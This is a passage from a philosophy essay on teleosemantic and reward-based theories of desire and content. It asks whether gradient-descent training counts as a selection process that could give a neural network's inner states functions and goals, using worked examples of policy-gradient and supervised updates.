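For Papineau, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. A desire has this purpose if some past process of selection favoured it, or more precisely the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. Papineau counts learning as selection alongside natural selection, as when a pigeon presses a bar because pressing it has brought food before. So people can acquire desires with new satisfaction conditions during their lives.

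This differs from the most widely held theory of desire, on which wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a counterexample from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes her more likely to serve that way. She does not want to double fault, though the theory implies that she does. A theory based on functions avoids this error, because causing double faults is not the function of such a belief.

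Papineau derives the content of beliefs from the content of desires. The belief that it is raining has no characteristic result, since it leads one person to fetch an umbrella and another to put out a bucket. Selection could therefore favour beliefs only for helping people's actions achieve what their desires were for. So a belief's truth condition is whatever must hold for actions based on it to achieve what the accompanying desires are for.

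Papineau's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a trip to the fridge. Suppose that selection favoured a certain desire because it got people food. That desire now combines with a belief to make someone walk to the fridge. The walk will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so the content of the belief is that there is food in the fridge. This content does not depend on what caused the belief. *Is Representation Rife?* gives a later version in which a forgetful person's belief reflects what the fridge used to contain, but its content is still that there is ice-cream in the fridge now. A different desire, however, can change the content. If the person had wanted to cool down, the same walk would have succeeded only if the fridge was cold, and the belief would have been that the fridge was cold.

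Most actions depend on several beliefs. Someone who walks to the fridge for food may be right that there is food in it, but will still fail if they are wrong about where the kitchen is. Papineau therefore assigns truth conditions to all of a person's beliefs together, like solving simultaneous equations. Each belief's truth condition is the one that would guarantee the action's success if the other relevant beliefs were true.

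The principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires is not enough, without selection, to determine what beliefs and desires are about. Papineau compares relying on it alone to solving a single equation with two unknowns. Suppose we reinterpret every belief and desire about ice-cream as being about gravel. The person now wants gravel and believes that the shop sells it, and if the belief is true, going there will satisfy the desire, so the principle still holds. Selection excludes this interpretation because past versions of the desire persisted because they got people ice-cream, not gravel.

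Papineau offers a reason to expect selection histories to match the desires that people ordinarily attribute to one another. People who want ice-cream and have true beliefs tend to get ice-cream, although the brain states involved presumably differ from person to person. Papineau argues that it would be an incredible coincidence for such different states to have the same result unless selection had preserved them for producing it. If this argument works, it supports expecting a match in most cases, but not all.

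Papineau also thinks that history can settle questions that everyday psychology leaves open. In his example, a woman has a recurring desire that takes her to a spot in a park, but she does not know whether she goes for the flowers, the restful atmosphere or something else. Papineau holds that there is still a fact about which earlier effect caused the desire to persist, and that this effect is what she wants. As with the model that collects gold coins, her behaviour fits several aims, and her history is supposed to determine which one she has.

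### Instructions and inherited functions

Millikan distinguishes representations that describe from those that direct. A describing state corresponds to a condition that its consumer needs in order to succeed, and a directing state corresponds to a result that its consumer has the function of bringing about. In simple creatures, one state may both describe and direct. Millikan calls these states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. The frog's state R is a good candidate. It always prompts the same response, so Papineau suggests reading it as an instruction to snap as well as a report of something to snap at.

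In a system that has both, beliefs and desires are different states that do different jobs. Papineau allows such a system to be simple. A creature would qualify if its innate drives and sensory states together triggered its behaviour, even if it was not conscious and its states had no sentence-like structure.

So far, the account covers only desires of types that selection has already had a chance to favour. Millikan's notion of a derived function extends it to new ones. Her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* gives the example of a chameleon, whose skin-colouring mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something new to its species, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. That pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon against that background. This function comes from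 the mechanism that produced the pattern, given the circumstances in which the mechanism was working.

Similarly, natural selection never favoured a desire for ice-cream, but Papineau says that such a desire can have a derived function. However, a state has a derived function only if the older mechanism that produces it follows a general rule, such as the chameleon's rule of matching the background. A desire-forming mechanism needs a rule connecting each new desire with a particular outcome. If its rule were just to form desires that help the animal reproduce, every new desire would be a desire for offspring.

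### Hard cases

The same difficulty arises for the desire for sex, which natural selection has already favoured. Selection favoured it because sex led to offspring, but a couple who use contraception can still get what they want. Papineau accepts that the desire has the functions of producing sex, conception and healthy children. To choose among them, he uses Neander's idea of a specific function, as he later did for the frog. If sex does not lead to conception, the reproductive organs may be at fault, but the desire has not malfunctioned. So its specific function is to bring about sex, and sex is what satisfies it.

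This gives the right answer, but the test behind it seems too simple. Papineau says that the desire is malfunctioning if there is no sexual activity. But a healthy desire for sex can go unsatisfied because there is no willing partner, or because the person has false beliefs about who is willing. One could also say that the desire has performed its function once it prompts an attempt.

A note in Papineau's 1993 chapter gives a criterion that seems better. The purpose specific to a desire is the result it leads us to pursue whether or not we believe that result is a means to anything else. People still want chocolate after they accept that eating more of it will not help them pass on their genes, so their desire is for chocolate itself. This criterion works well, but it depends on what a desire would make its owner do now, so history alone no longer determines the desire's content.

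Papineau can also explain why natural selection did not give people a single desire to reproduce. Our ancestors could not easily work out which actions would leave the most descendants. It was much easier to work out how to get food, warmth and sex, which went along with reproductive success well enough, though never perfectly. Papineau imagines a coward, Cuthbert, who wants above all to avoid injury and so tends to miss the biological rewards of winning battles. Natural selection might compensate by making Cuthbert falsely believe that he will not be hurt. He would then fight, to his biological advantage, but he would not get what he wants.

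Other desires are harder for teleosemantics to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. Probably nobody has wanted this before. If each desire as a whole gets its content from its own history of selection, this one has no content when it first occurs.

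A desire for rain tomorrow may be common, but it does nothing to make rain fall, so selection cannot have favoured it for bringing rain. The same is true of the desire to be immortal. One could call these states wishes and reserve "desire" for states that can guide action. That seems reasonable for the wish never to have been born, but less so for a farmer's desire for rain during a drought.

Some desires bring about their own satisfaction but harm their owners or their owners' genes. The entry mentions the desire to smoke and the desire to kill one's children. Smoking may be the easier case for Papineau, because he counts learning as selection, and learning can reinforce a desire for cigarettes even if they damage the lungs. It is much less plausible that any selection process favoured the desire to kill one's children because of its result.

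The usual, combinatorial reply is that a desire consists of concepts, and that each concept either has its own history or is built from simpler concepts that have one. The concepts *tree*, *dance* and *carrot* got their contents in ordinary ways, and anyone who has them can combine them into a new desire. It does not matter whether the desire has occurred before, can cause its own satisfaction or does its owner any good. The reply even covers the desire to find a unicorn, if the concept of a unicorn is built from concepts such as *horse* and *horn*.

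The reply may look ad hoc for Papineau, because his theory starts from whole beliefs and desires, and concepts get their content from the part they play in these. The encyclopedia raises the question of why the desire to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb should get its content by combining concepts when the belief that there is food in the fridge does not.

But Papineau also has a reason for dividing beliefs into concepts that doesn't depend on strange desires. Snow is always white and grass is always green, so the belief that snow is white will fulfil its purpose if and only if grass is green. Yet the belief is obviously not about grass. To exclude this reading, he considers what the concepts *snow* and *white* contribute to all the beliefs in which they occur, and builds the truth condition from those contributions. He adds that most of this could be applied to desires.

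The reply still has two drawbacks. First, it needs an account of which concepts are basic and how people build the rest from them. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that hardly any of the concepts expressed by ordinary words are built from simpler ones, though many philosophers and psychologists disagree. Second, the original formula no longer applies to every desire. A desire that gets its satisfaction condition from its parts need not have been selected for bringing that condition about. A person can even combine concepts supplied by selection into a desire that would have been selected against.

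### The kimu

Paul Pietroski made up a story in 1992 to show that theories like Millikan's give implausible accounts of what creatures perceive and want. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures, and their only enemies are the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. The kimu enjoys the sensation, so every morning it climbs the nearest hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. The snorf are bad at climbing hills. For this reason alone, kimu with the mutation do better than the others, and the mutation spreads.

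Pietroski wants to say that B represents red and that the kimu like looking at red things. On Millikan's theory, however, B's content depends on the condition that made the kimu's response useful. Approaching red things was useful only when it took the kimu away from the snorf. So on her theory, B means that there are no snorf in that direction. Nothing in a kimu's brain represents red, so no kimu has ever wanted to see red.

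In Pietroski's test, someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and the kimu eagerly join the crowd. Present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of them, so it seems odd to credit them with thoughts about where the snorf are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts that B represents there being fewer snorf this way, a consequence Pietroski finds odd. She replies that a state can represent one property while another property causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is food this way, because it cannot see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that Millikan's interpretation makes better sense of the kimu's behaviour, because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at red flowers.

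Price's argument is not very convincing. Wanting to watch the sunrise is a perfectly good reason to climb a hill. And if the kimu want to avoid snorf, we can explain their behaviour at the flag only by supposing that they cannot correctly represent snorf when something red is nearby.

Neander's theory implies, as Pietroski wanted, that B means red. The kimu's mechanism responded to red and never to the absence of snorf, so selection can have favoured it only for responding to red. The absence of snorf explains why the mechanism spread, but is not part of what B means. This is a natural account of B. However, Neander's theory covers only perception, so it does not explain what the kimu want.

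In 2016 Papineau replied that Pietroski's intuition depends on details missing from the original story. If B only makes the kimu avoid the snorf, it seems natural enough for B to represent the danger or its absence. But we may be imagining creatures with general-purpose vision, which also use B to find apples or avoid blood. Then B's content would be whatever condition made all of these activities succeed, and that could well be red.

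The kimu's attraction to red resembles the human desire for sex, since red led to safety much as sex led to children. But specific functions do not clearly show that the kimu want red in the same way that people want sex. After sex, other organs take over and may be at fault if there is no child, whereas once a kimu has reached something red, no other part of it has the job of keeping snorf away.

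The flag test does not settle the matter either, because kimu that wanted safety and took the flag as a sign of it would run to the flag just as eagerly as kimu that wanted red. The chocolate criterion suggests a better test, which is to teach the kimu to recognise snorf and to know that they are dangerous, and then to put up the flag again. If the kimu still head for it, that is good evidence that they want red for its own sake.

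### Desire as reward

Another group of theories defines desire in terms of learning. Dretske suggested in 1988 that an animal's desires determine which outcomes drive its learning from reward. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory of desire in 2004, and he and Nomy Arpaly defended a version of it in 2014. On their view, wanting something for its own sake means treating it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers this kind of learning.

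Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains how the theory works and proposes a change to it. The reward system continuously computes how much reward the animal is getting now and how much it can expect in the next moment. It then compares what the animal got with what it expected:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

A positive signal raises the value the system assigns to the object and makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A negative signal does the opposite. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive signal, he wanted the smile, or something it showed, such as his partner's approval. The desire is the lasting arrangement in his brain that allows a representation of the smile to produce this momentary signal, so Juan has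 the desire even when he is asleep.

Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder's theory attributes the wrong desires to people. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he finds it far too sweet. The theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted a certain taste and did not know that frog legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the chocolate, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them. On his revised theory, to desire something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding.

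He supports this with an argument about timing. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct one of two levers when a light blinked. At first, the learning signal came when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, it came when the light blinked instead. A desire has to cause action before its object arrives, and only the system's expectations are active early enough to do so. This is a good argument about the episodes of wanting that immediately cause action, but it is less decisive about lasting desires, because what the monkeys find rewarding also explains why they come to expect reward from the light.

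Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike predictions, cannot be true or false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ only in how we should use them. For example, someone who believes it will be sunny but wakes to clouds should change the belief, while someone who wants it to be sunny should use a weather machine, if there is one.

The choice between the two versions affects how we judge people with addictions, whose reward systems persistently overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that this overestimate adds a motivating force that is not part of the desire, which makes the person less blameworthy. Pober counts the inflated expectation as part of the desire, so it can't excuse the person in this way.

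Papineau had already objected to Dretske's version. Going to the corner shop has often got him chocolate, but he has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. So a desire can be satisfied without reinforcing the behaviour that satisfied it. Arpaly and Schroeder's version seems able to answer this objection. When chocolate arrives exactly as expected, there is no learning signal to make the trip more attractive, but the reward system still treats chocolate as a reward.

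Reward theories also handle the hard cases fairly easily. Sex can drive learning whether or not it leads to children, and cigarettes can drive learning even though they are harmful. Rain can count as a reward for a farmer who can do nothing to bring it about. But these theories are harder to apply to neural networks than the word "reward" suggests. An animal's reward system is part of the animal, but the program that computes rewards in training is not part of the network, so the network may not treat an outcome as a reward even if the program does.

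Reward theories also need a theory of content. According to Schroeder, a desire gets its content from the perceptions and thoughts that can trigger the reward system, and something else must explain what those perceptions and thoughts are about. The kimu enjoy being in state B, so B presumably drives their learning. Whether they want red or safety then depends on what B represents, which Millikan and Neander disagree about.

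## Gradient descent as a selection process

Papineau counts learning as a form of selection, so a pigeon that learns to press a bar for food can acquire states with new functions. Whether the same goes for a neural network depends on what gradient descent does to it. Let θ stand for the full list of the network's parameters and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step applies the rule

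θ ← θ − η∇L

where the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Gradient descent changes a single network, and nothing reproduces. Frogs, by contrast, got their visual systems because frogs varied and some left more offspring than others. Philosophers disagree about how far a process can depart from this pattern and still create functions.

### What selection requires

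Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, starts from a general definition by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. They define selection as repeated cycles in which items vary, interact with an environment and replicate, and the interaction causes some to replicate more than others. A definition that drops replication would presumably still require that some variants last or spread and others do not, because of what the variants do.

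Variation is hard to find in the update rule. The training program calculates how networks with slightly higher or lower parameters would have performed, without building them, so the actual network's rivals are only hypothetical. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in the random parameters that training starts with. Some of these initial patterns happen to reduce the error, and gradient descent amplifies them and weakens others. This description is reasonable, but the patterns all exist together in one network, so they are more like the organs of one animal than like rival animals.

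The whole network does not seem to undergo differential retention either. Kingsbury suggests that B is a copy of A only if they share some properties, A causes B, and B would have lacked some of those properties if A had lacked them. Successive versions of a network meet these conditions. (Meeting them is not enough to make B a copy of A, since last week's food may have given someone the energy to find this week's.) But every version has exactly one successor, so none leaves more than any other. Differential retention is easier to find inside the network, where some connections grow during training and others shrink.

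The requirement that gradient descent meets best is that a trait's effects explain why it lasts. Each update changes a parameter in proportion to how much changing it would affect the loss. If changing it would have no effect, the parameter stays at its random starting value, and we are not tempted to say that this value has a function.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think gradient descent is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. They argue that configurations of weights (the parameters that set the strengths of connections) are more likely to persist if they reduce prediction error, much as traits are more likely to persist if they increase fitness. The function of a configuration therefore depends on its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction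 of lower loss, but they consider this difference irrelevant because both processes optimise something and so create a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Randomness seems inessential to selected-effects functions. Such a function requires that past effects explain a present trait, and directed change makes that explanation more direct. But optimisation alone cannot create functions. A ball rolling into a valley also moves downward at each moment, and nobody thinks that being low is the function of its position.

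### A policy with two options

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, because the model tries things out. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and one of the simplest has a single parameter, z, and two options. It picks A with probability

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and otherwise picks B. Suppose that A earns Δ more reward than B. The expected reward is then B's reward plus pΔ. Since p changes with z at the rate p(1−p), the expected reward changes with z at the rate p(1−p)Δ. Policy gradient, which is gradient descent with expected reward in place of negative loss, therefore makes the update

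z ← z + ηp(1−p)Δ

If p = 0.5, Δ = 1 and η = 1, then z rises from 0 to 0.25 and p rises to about 0.56. A second step takes p to about 0.62.

This is the average update. In practice the program usually does not know Δ, so it lets the policy pick an option and then adjusts z by the reward times the slope of the logarithm of that option's probability. The slope is 1−p for A and −p for B. Suppose that A earns 2 and B earns 1. Starting from p = 0.5 with η = 1, trying A raises z by 1, and trying B lowers it by 0.5. Each option makes its own repetition more likely, but A does so more strongly, and on average z rises by 0.25 as before. (Many programs first subtract a typical reward, so that options that do worse than usual become less likely.)

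There is an exact match with evolutionary theory if one changes how the size of a step is measured. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how far it moves z. In this example, that means dividing the slope by p(1−p), which statisticians call the Fisher information. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, z now rises at the rate Δ, and so

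dp/dt = p(1−p)Δ

The replicator equation for two types, A and B, describes a large population of organisms that breed true. A's share of the population, p, grows at a rate equal to p times the gap between A's fitness and the population's average fitness. If A is fitter than B by Δ, that gap is (1−p)Δ.

The ordinary gradient has an extra factor of p(1−p) compared with the natural gradient, so dp/dt = p²(1−p)²Δ. Both increase the probability of the better option, but the ordinary gradient does so much more slowly when that option is rare. At p = 0.01, the better option spreads about a hundred times faster under the natural gradient.

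So a single policy can change just as a population does, with the probabilities of its options in place of the shares of types. This answers the objection that there is no population, at least for behaviour. The match does not prove that policy gradient gives anything a function, because the equation describes how shares change regardless of what they are shares of. It also depends on the example being simple. In a large network, the same parameters contribute to many behaviours, so rewarding one behaviour can change the probability of others that the model never produced in training. Genes that affect several traits are a partial counterpart in biology.

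Another possible objection is that a later choice of A is not a copy of an earlier one, since both result from z. Kingsbury considers the same worry about operant conditioning, using a pigeon that pecks a button for food. One peck does not directly produce the next, and both seem to come from an inner state of the bird. But a mother's heart does not directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions. Kingsbury concludes that operant conditioning may well be selection. The case for the two-option policy is at least as strong, because each rewarded choice of A raises z and so makes later choices of A more likely.

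### Selection and instruction

Supervised learning works differently, because each example comes with the right answer. If the answer is A, the usual loss is −log p, and the update is

z ← z + η(1−p)

If p = 0.5 and η = 1, the supervised update raises z by 0.5 and p to about 0.62, even if the policy did not sample A. Supervised and policy gradient updates differ most when A is unlikely. At p = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the supervised update raises z by 0.99η, whereas policy gradient raises it by about 0.01η on average, because the policy rarely samples A.

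Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, credit the neuroscientist George Dragoi with a distinction between selection and instruction. In selection, the candidate solutions exist before the system meets the problem. The standard example is the immune system, which makes a huge variety of antibodies by shuffling DNA semi-randomly. An infection then favours the ones that happen to fit. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* recounts that the first theories of antibodies were instructive and that selective theories later replaced them.

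Hamidi and Deacon compare gradient methods with Lamarck's view of evolution, because an objective drives the changes. They compare Darwin's view with algorithms in which candidates vary at random and need only survive. They think both kinds of process are valid ways to learn, but do not discuss whether both create functions.

Kingsbury's examples suggest that instruction is not a selection process. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may believe it at once without considering any other city, so no alternatives compete. Supervised training looks similar, since the program in effect gives the network the answer.

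But the contrast is less sharp than it appears. A language model assigns some probability to every possible next word before it gets the correct one, and the update raises the probability of that word at the expense of others. So alternatives exist beforehand, unlike in the Paris case. If a program rewarded the two-option policy with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the average policy-gradient update would be ηp(1−p), which is the supervised update multiplied by p, so the two methods push in the same direction.

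The training example also doesn't specify what should happen inside the network. It specifies only an output, which many different inner mechanisms could produce. The update to each connection depends on the signals the network produced while making its prediction, and on how those signals affected the loss. Supervised learning is therefore much less like instruction for inner states than for outputs, and past effects still help to explain why the mechanisms are there. The gradient does instruct each parameter by specifying which way to move, but this is equally true of policy gradient, even though the outputs there compete with one another.

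### Retention without reproduction

The best case for functions in trained networks comes from philosophers who deny that selection requires reproduction. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, holds that a trait's function is the activity that caused it to reproduce more than others in a population or to be retained when others were not. His main argument is that selected effects don't need reproduction to do what they are supposed to do, which is to explain why a trait exists and make malfunction possible. If a trait has lasted because of what it did, that history explains the trait's existence equally well, and the trait can still fail to do the same thing later.

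Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019), apply this to the brain. They imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The first connection is active when the rat approaches something red and gets food, and the second is active when it approaches something blue and gets none, so the first survives and the second disappears. Garson and Papineau say that the first connection now has the function of causing the rat to feed. Its activity represents something edible on the usual consumer-based view, or something red on Neander's view, and neither view requires the rat's ancestors to have seen these objects.

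They reject the suggestion that a neural connection reproduces by helping its neuron form more connections. A woman may have a second child because she enjoys her first so much, but that doesn't make the second a copy of the first. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, is more willing to treat learning as a kind of reproduction. Either approach would allow new functions to arise within a lifetime.

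The standard objection to Garson's theory is that it also gives functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away sooner than hard ones, so the hard ones persist because they are hard. But hardness is not for anything, and a rock does not malfunction when it erodes. Garson first replied that members of a population must affect one another's prospects, and that scattered rocks do not. Neander then pointed out that rocks in a pile grind each other down. Garson next required each member to interact with many others, but his critics replied that rocks crashing down a mountain or turning in a rock tumbler do this too.

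In his latest version, Garson defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect each other's prospects by using shared resources. Animals at a pool qualify, because what one drinks is unavailable to the rest, and so do animals that help one another to drink. A hard rock that wears down a softer one does not qualify, because it does not use anything the softer rock needed. Garson adds that requiring reproduction would not have solved the problem. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that accidentally duplicates smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, and their smoothness does not have a function either.

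The two-option policy fits Garson's new condition fairly well. The probabilities of A and B must add up to one, so A's can rise only if B's falls. It is less obvious that the parts of a network share a resource, but the remaining error may play that role. Suppose a network should output 1, and its output is the sum of two signals, w₁ times an input of 1 and w₂ times an input of 0.5. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error, so each update to a weight is proportional to the error times that weight's input. Training ends with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, so the first signal contributes 0.8 and the second 0.2. Without the first signal, the second would have grown until it contributed the full 1, but the first removed most of the error that would have made it grow.

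This example has the structure that Garson wanted and that the rocks lacked, though it is a stretch to call error a resource, since nothing consumes it as an animal consumes water. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a connection that stops reducing the loss tends to fade. Connections in these networks therefore persist partly because they keep reducing the loss.

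Other accounts support a similar conclusion with fewer conditions. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* argues that natural selection should not be the standard for judging other processes, and proposes that differential reinforcement is enough for selection. In Shea's theory, learning from feedback is one of the processes that can stabilise an outcome and so give a system functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, treating training as the process that determines which dispositions persist.

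Training seems to be selection in Garson's sense when outputs compete for probability, and arguably also when inner mechanisms compete to reduce the same error. It is not selection in the sense of Hull and his co-authors, unless repeated behaviours count as copies. A teleosemanticist who insists on reproduction could use Millikan's derived functions, as the philosopher Brandon Conley does for the brain. A connection in a brain can derive a function from the learning mechanism that shaped it, and that mechanism got its own function from natural selection. But a training program got its function from the people who wrote it, so applying this account to a network would make the network's functions depend on its programmers' purposes.

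### What training keeps

If every weight configuration has the function of reducing the loss, then we learn very little from knowing a configuration's function. It is like saying that hearts, lungs and eyes all have the function of increasing fitness. A useful account has to identify how a particular part reduced the loss, just as we explain that hearts increased fitness by pumping blood.

Cappelen and Dever (2021) make a related point in *Making AI Intelligible*. In their example, a bank trains a program to approve or reject loans, and the only feedback is the bank's overall financial health. They argue that interpreting the program's "yes" as "this loan will improve the bank's financial health" confuses what the program detects with why it detects it. If a human adviser given the same task claimed to be looking for loans with exactly that property, we would think he was holding something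 back. He must be looking for some other feature of the applications, and he looks for it because loans with that feature help the bank.

The function also has to belong to something, and the smallest candidate is a single weight. The update rule gives every weight its own slope, but the effect of a weight depends on all the others. The same value could help one network recognise cats and another add numbers, so it would be strange to say that the weight represents either. Garson and Papineau assign a function to a single connection in their example, but they note that the same account applies to a pathway of many connections.

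A circuit, meaning a group of connections that together do some job, is a better counterpart of an organ. Its parts can persist because of an effect they have only together, and we can ask what the circuit did that reduced the loss. However, circuits may overlap, and researchers may disagree about where one ends. If there are several equally good ways to divide the network into circuits, there may be several equally good accounts of its functions.

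Goldstein and Levinstein think that activation patterns, the signals that pass through a network while it processes an input, represent the world. They distinguish these from the more permanent weights. Their argument has a gap, because they assign functions to weights but contents to activations. Teleosemanticists already have a way to fill it. Frogs inherited a mechanism that produces the state R, not particular occurrences of R, and R gets its content from the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. In the same way, training can preserve a circuit, and the circuit can have the function of producing a certain activation pattern in certain conditions.

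The whole policy is the least promising unit for explaining content, although it may undergo selection in the most literal sense. Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best. This selection may give the chosen model the function of performing well on their tests, but it does not determine what any of the model's inner states are about.

If a model has a goal state, the natural proposal is that the state is an activation pattern. On this proposal, one circuit produces the pattern, other circuits turn it into plans and actions, and training preserved this arrangement because of an outcome it brought about.

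### Whether the content comes from people

People choose a network's loss, select its training examples and often rate its outputs. Hamidi and Deacon observe that the rewards in artificial reinforcement learning ultimately come from engineers' design decisions, whereas an animal's rewards ultimately come from evolution. So perhaps a network has functions only in the way a hammer does. In Ramana, Steve and John's *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Steve calls the hammer's function "derived" because it depends on people's intentions. If someone starts using the hammer only as a doorstop, Steve thinks there is no deep fact about whether it still has the function of pounding nails.

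If so, teleosemantics could not use these functions to explain content without circularity. But Garson distinguishes a selection process that involves minds from a function that consists in what somebody thinks. In sexual selection, an animal's preferences may help determine which traits spread. Once they have spread, their functions depend on that history, not on anyone's present interests or values. He says the same of the selection of artefacts.

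Selective breeding is a middle case between frogs and hammers. Suppose a breeder wants placid dogs and keeps whichever puppies are quiet when she visits the kennel. Some are placid, and others are quiet because they are afraid of her. The traits that spread are the ones that made puppies quiet during her visits. Her wish explains why she used this test, but the test and the puppies' behaviour explain which traits she preserved. If a machine had applied the same test, the same traits would have spread.

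A training program resembles that machine. In one common method, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores the model's answers. As with the dogs, people's minds help cause the selection, but which traits persist depends on the scores and on what earned them.

The comparison with breeding is imperfect because breeders have to wait for suitable variants to appear, whereas gradient descent alters the parameters directly. Developers can also control a model's training environment far more closely than a breeder can control a dog's life. But neither difference means that developers design the inner states, since they cannot say in advance what each circuit in a large network will be for, whereas a carpenter can do this for each part of a hammer.

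Whether function comes from designers' intentions or from training history affects what a model's goals would be. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of function for AI: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the AI, and the goals of people and AI considered as one system. They do not choose among these, though they suggest preferring the one that would give interpreters the most knowledge. If the designers' intentions determined a goal state's content, a model trained with a badly chosen reward would still have the intended goal but be bad at achieving it. The thesis that training fixes content therefore needs something closer to the second option, on which content depends on what helped the state to persist.

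The content is still borrowed in a sense, since without people's purposes there would have been no training. But this does not make the account circular, because human desires presumably got their contents from evolution and learning, long before anyone trained a network. Steve suggests a stricter standard, on which a system has a function "for itself" only if the system benefits when the function is performed. A network might fail this test, since it is hard to say what would benefit it, but selected-effects theories do not require such a benefit.

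### Whether a user must come first

Wu (2026) raises a different objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. On Wu's view, teleosemantics explains which content a state has if the system already uses states of that kind to guide its behaviour, but it does not explain how such a system first arises. Wu accepts that natural selection itself involves no representation, but holds that selection can give content only to states that an organised system already uses. This matters for networks because they start with random parameters, when no part of them yet uses anything as a representation.

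The objection would be decisive if the user had to be complete before training could favour the states it uses. But the two can develop together. Take a network with two parameters in a row. The first multiplies the input by a to give an inner signal, and the second multiplies that signal by b to give the output. If the input and the correct output are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error, the updates are

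a ← a + η(1−ab)b

b ← b + η(1−ab)a

So a grows only because b already passes on some of the signal, and b grows only because a already supplies some signal to pass on. If both start at 0.1 and the learning rate is small, they grow together until ab = 1 and the output is correct. If both start at exactly zero, neither changes. This is a very small example of a producer and a consumer becoming fitted to each other, as Millikan's theory requires, and no part has to understand the signal beforehand.

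Wu could reply that the inner signal is still only a statistical encoding. Wu is concerned with a richer kind of representation, which the system uses in ways that depend on what the representation is about. The system must also be able to make errors that its own organisation registers, not just errors that an observer would identify. Nothing in the two-parameter network meets this standard. But a frog that keeps snapping at pellets may not meet it either, and Millikan's theory does not require it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a state must do to count as a representation.

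Wu's argument does show that a history of falling loss is not enough. One also has to find mechanisms in the trained network that use the state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment of this kind by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the board from the model's activations. The probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

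The probe's success alone did not show that the model used the information, because the probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. So the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Later work suggests that the model may also rely on thousands of narrow rules, but the experiment is still good evidence that later parts of the network use what earlier parts produce. The corresponding evidence for a goal state would be that altering it redirects the model's plans towards a different outcome across many situations.

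## What each stage of training selects for, and when the result is a goal

The Othello model learned from one kind of signal, the next move in a list. A commercial chatbot usually learns from several in turn, starting with pre-training on text, often followed by training on people's ratings. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. If a state's function depends on what helped it persist, these signals could give a model's states different functions.

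### One answer, several standards

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams examines an account on which a structure inside a language model represents something only if it helps to explain the model's successes. Following Shea, he proposes that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it.

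Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but at first hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, the model answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its function is to name the actual capital, but succeeded if its function is to predict what people would write next, because most people still write "Warsaw".

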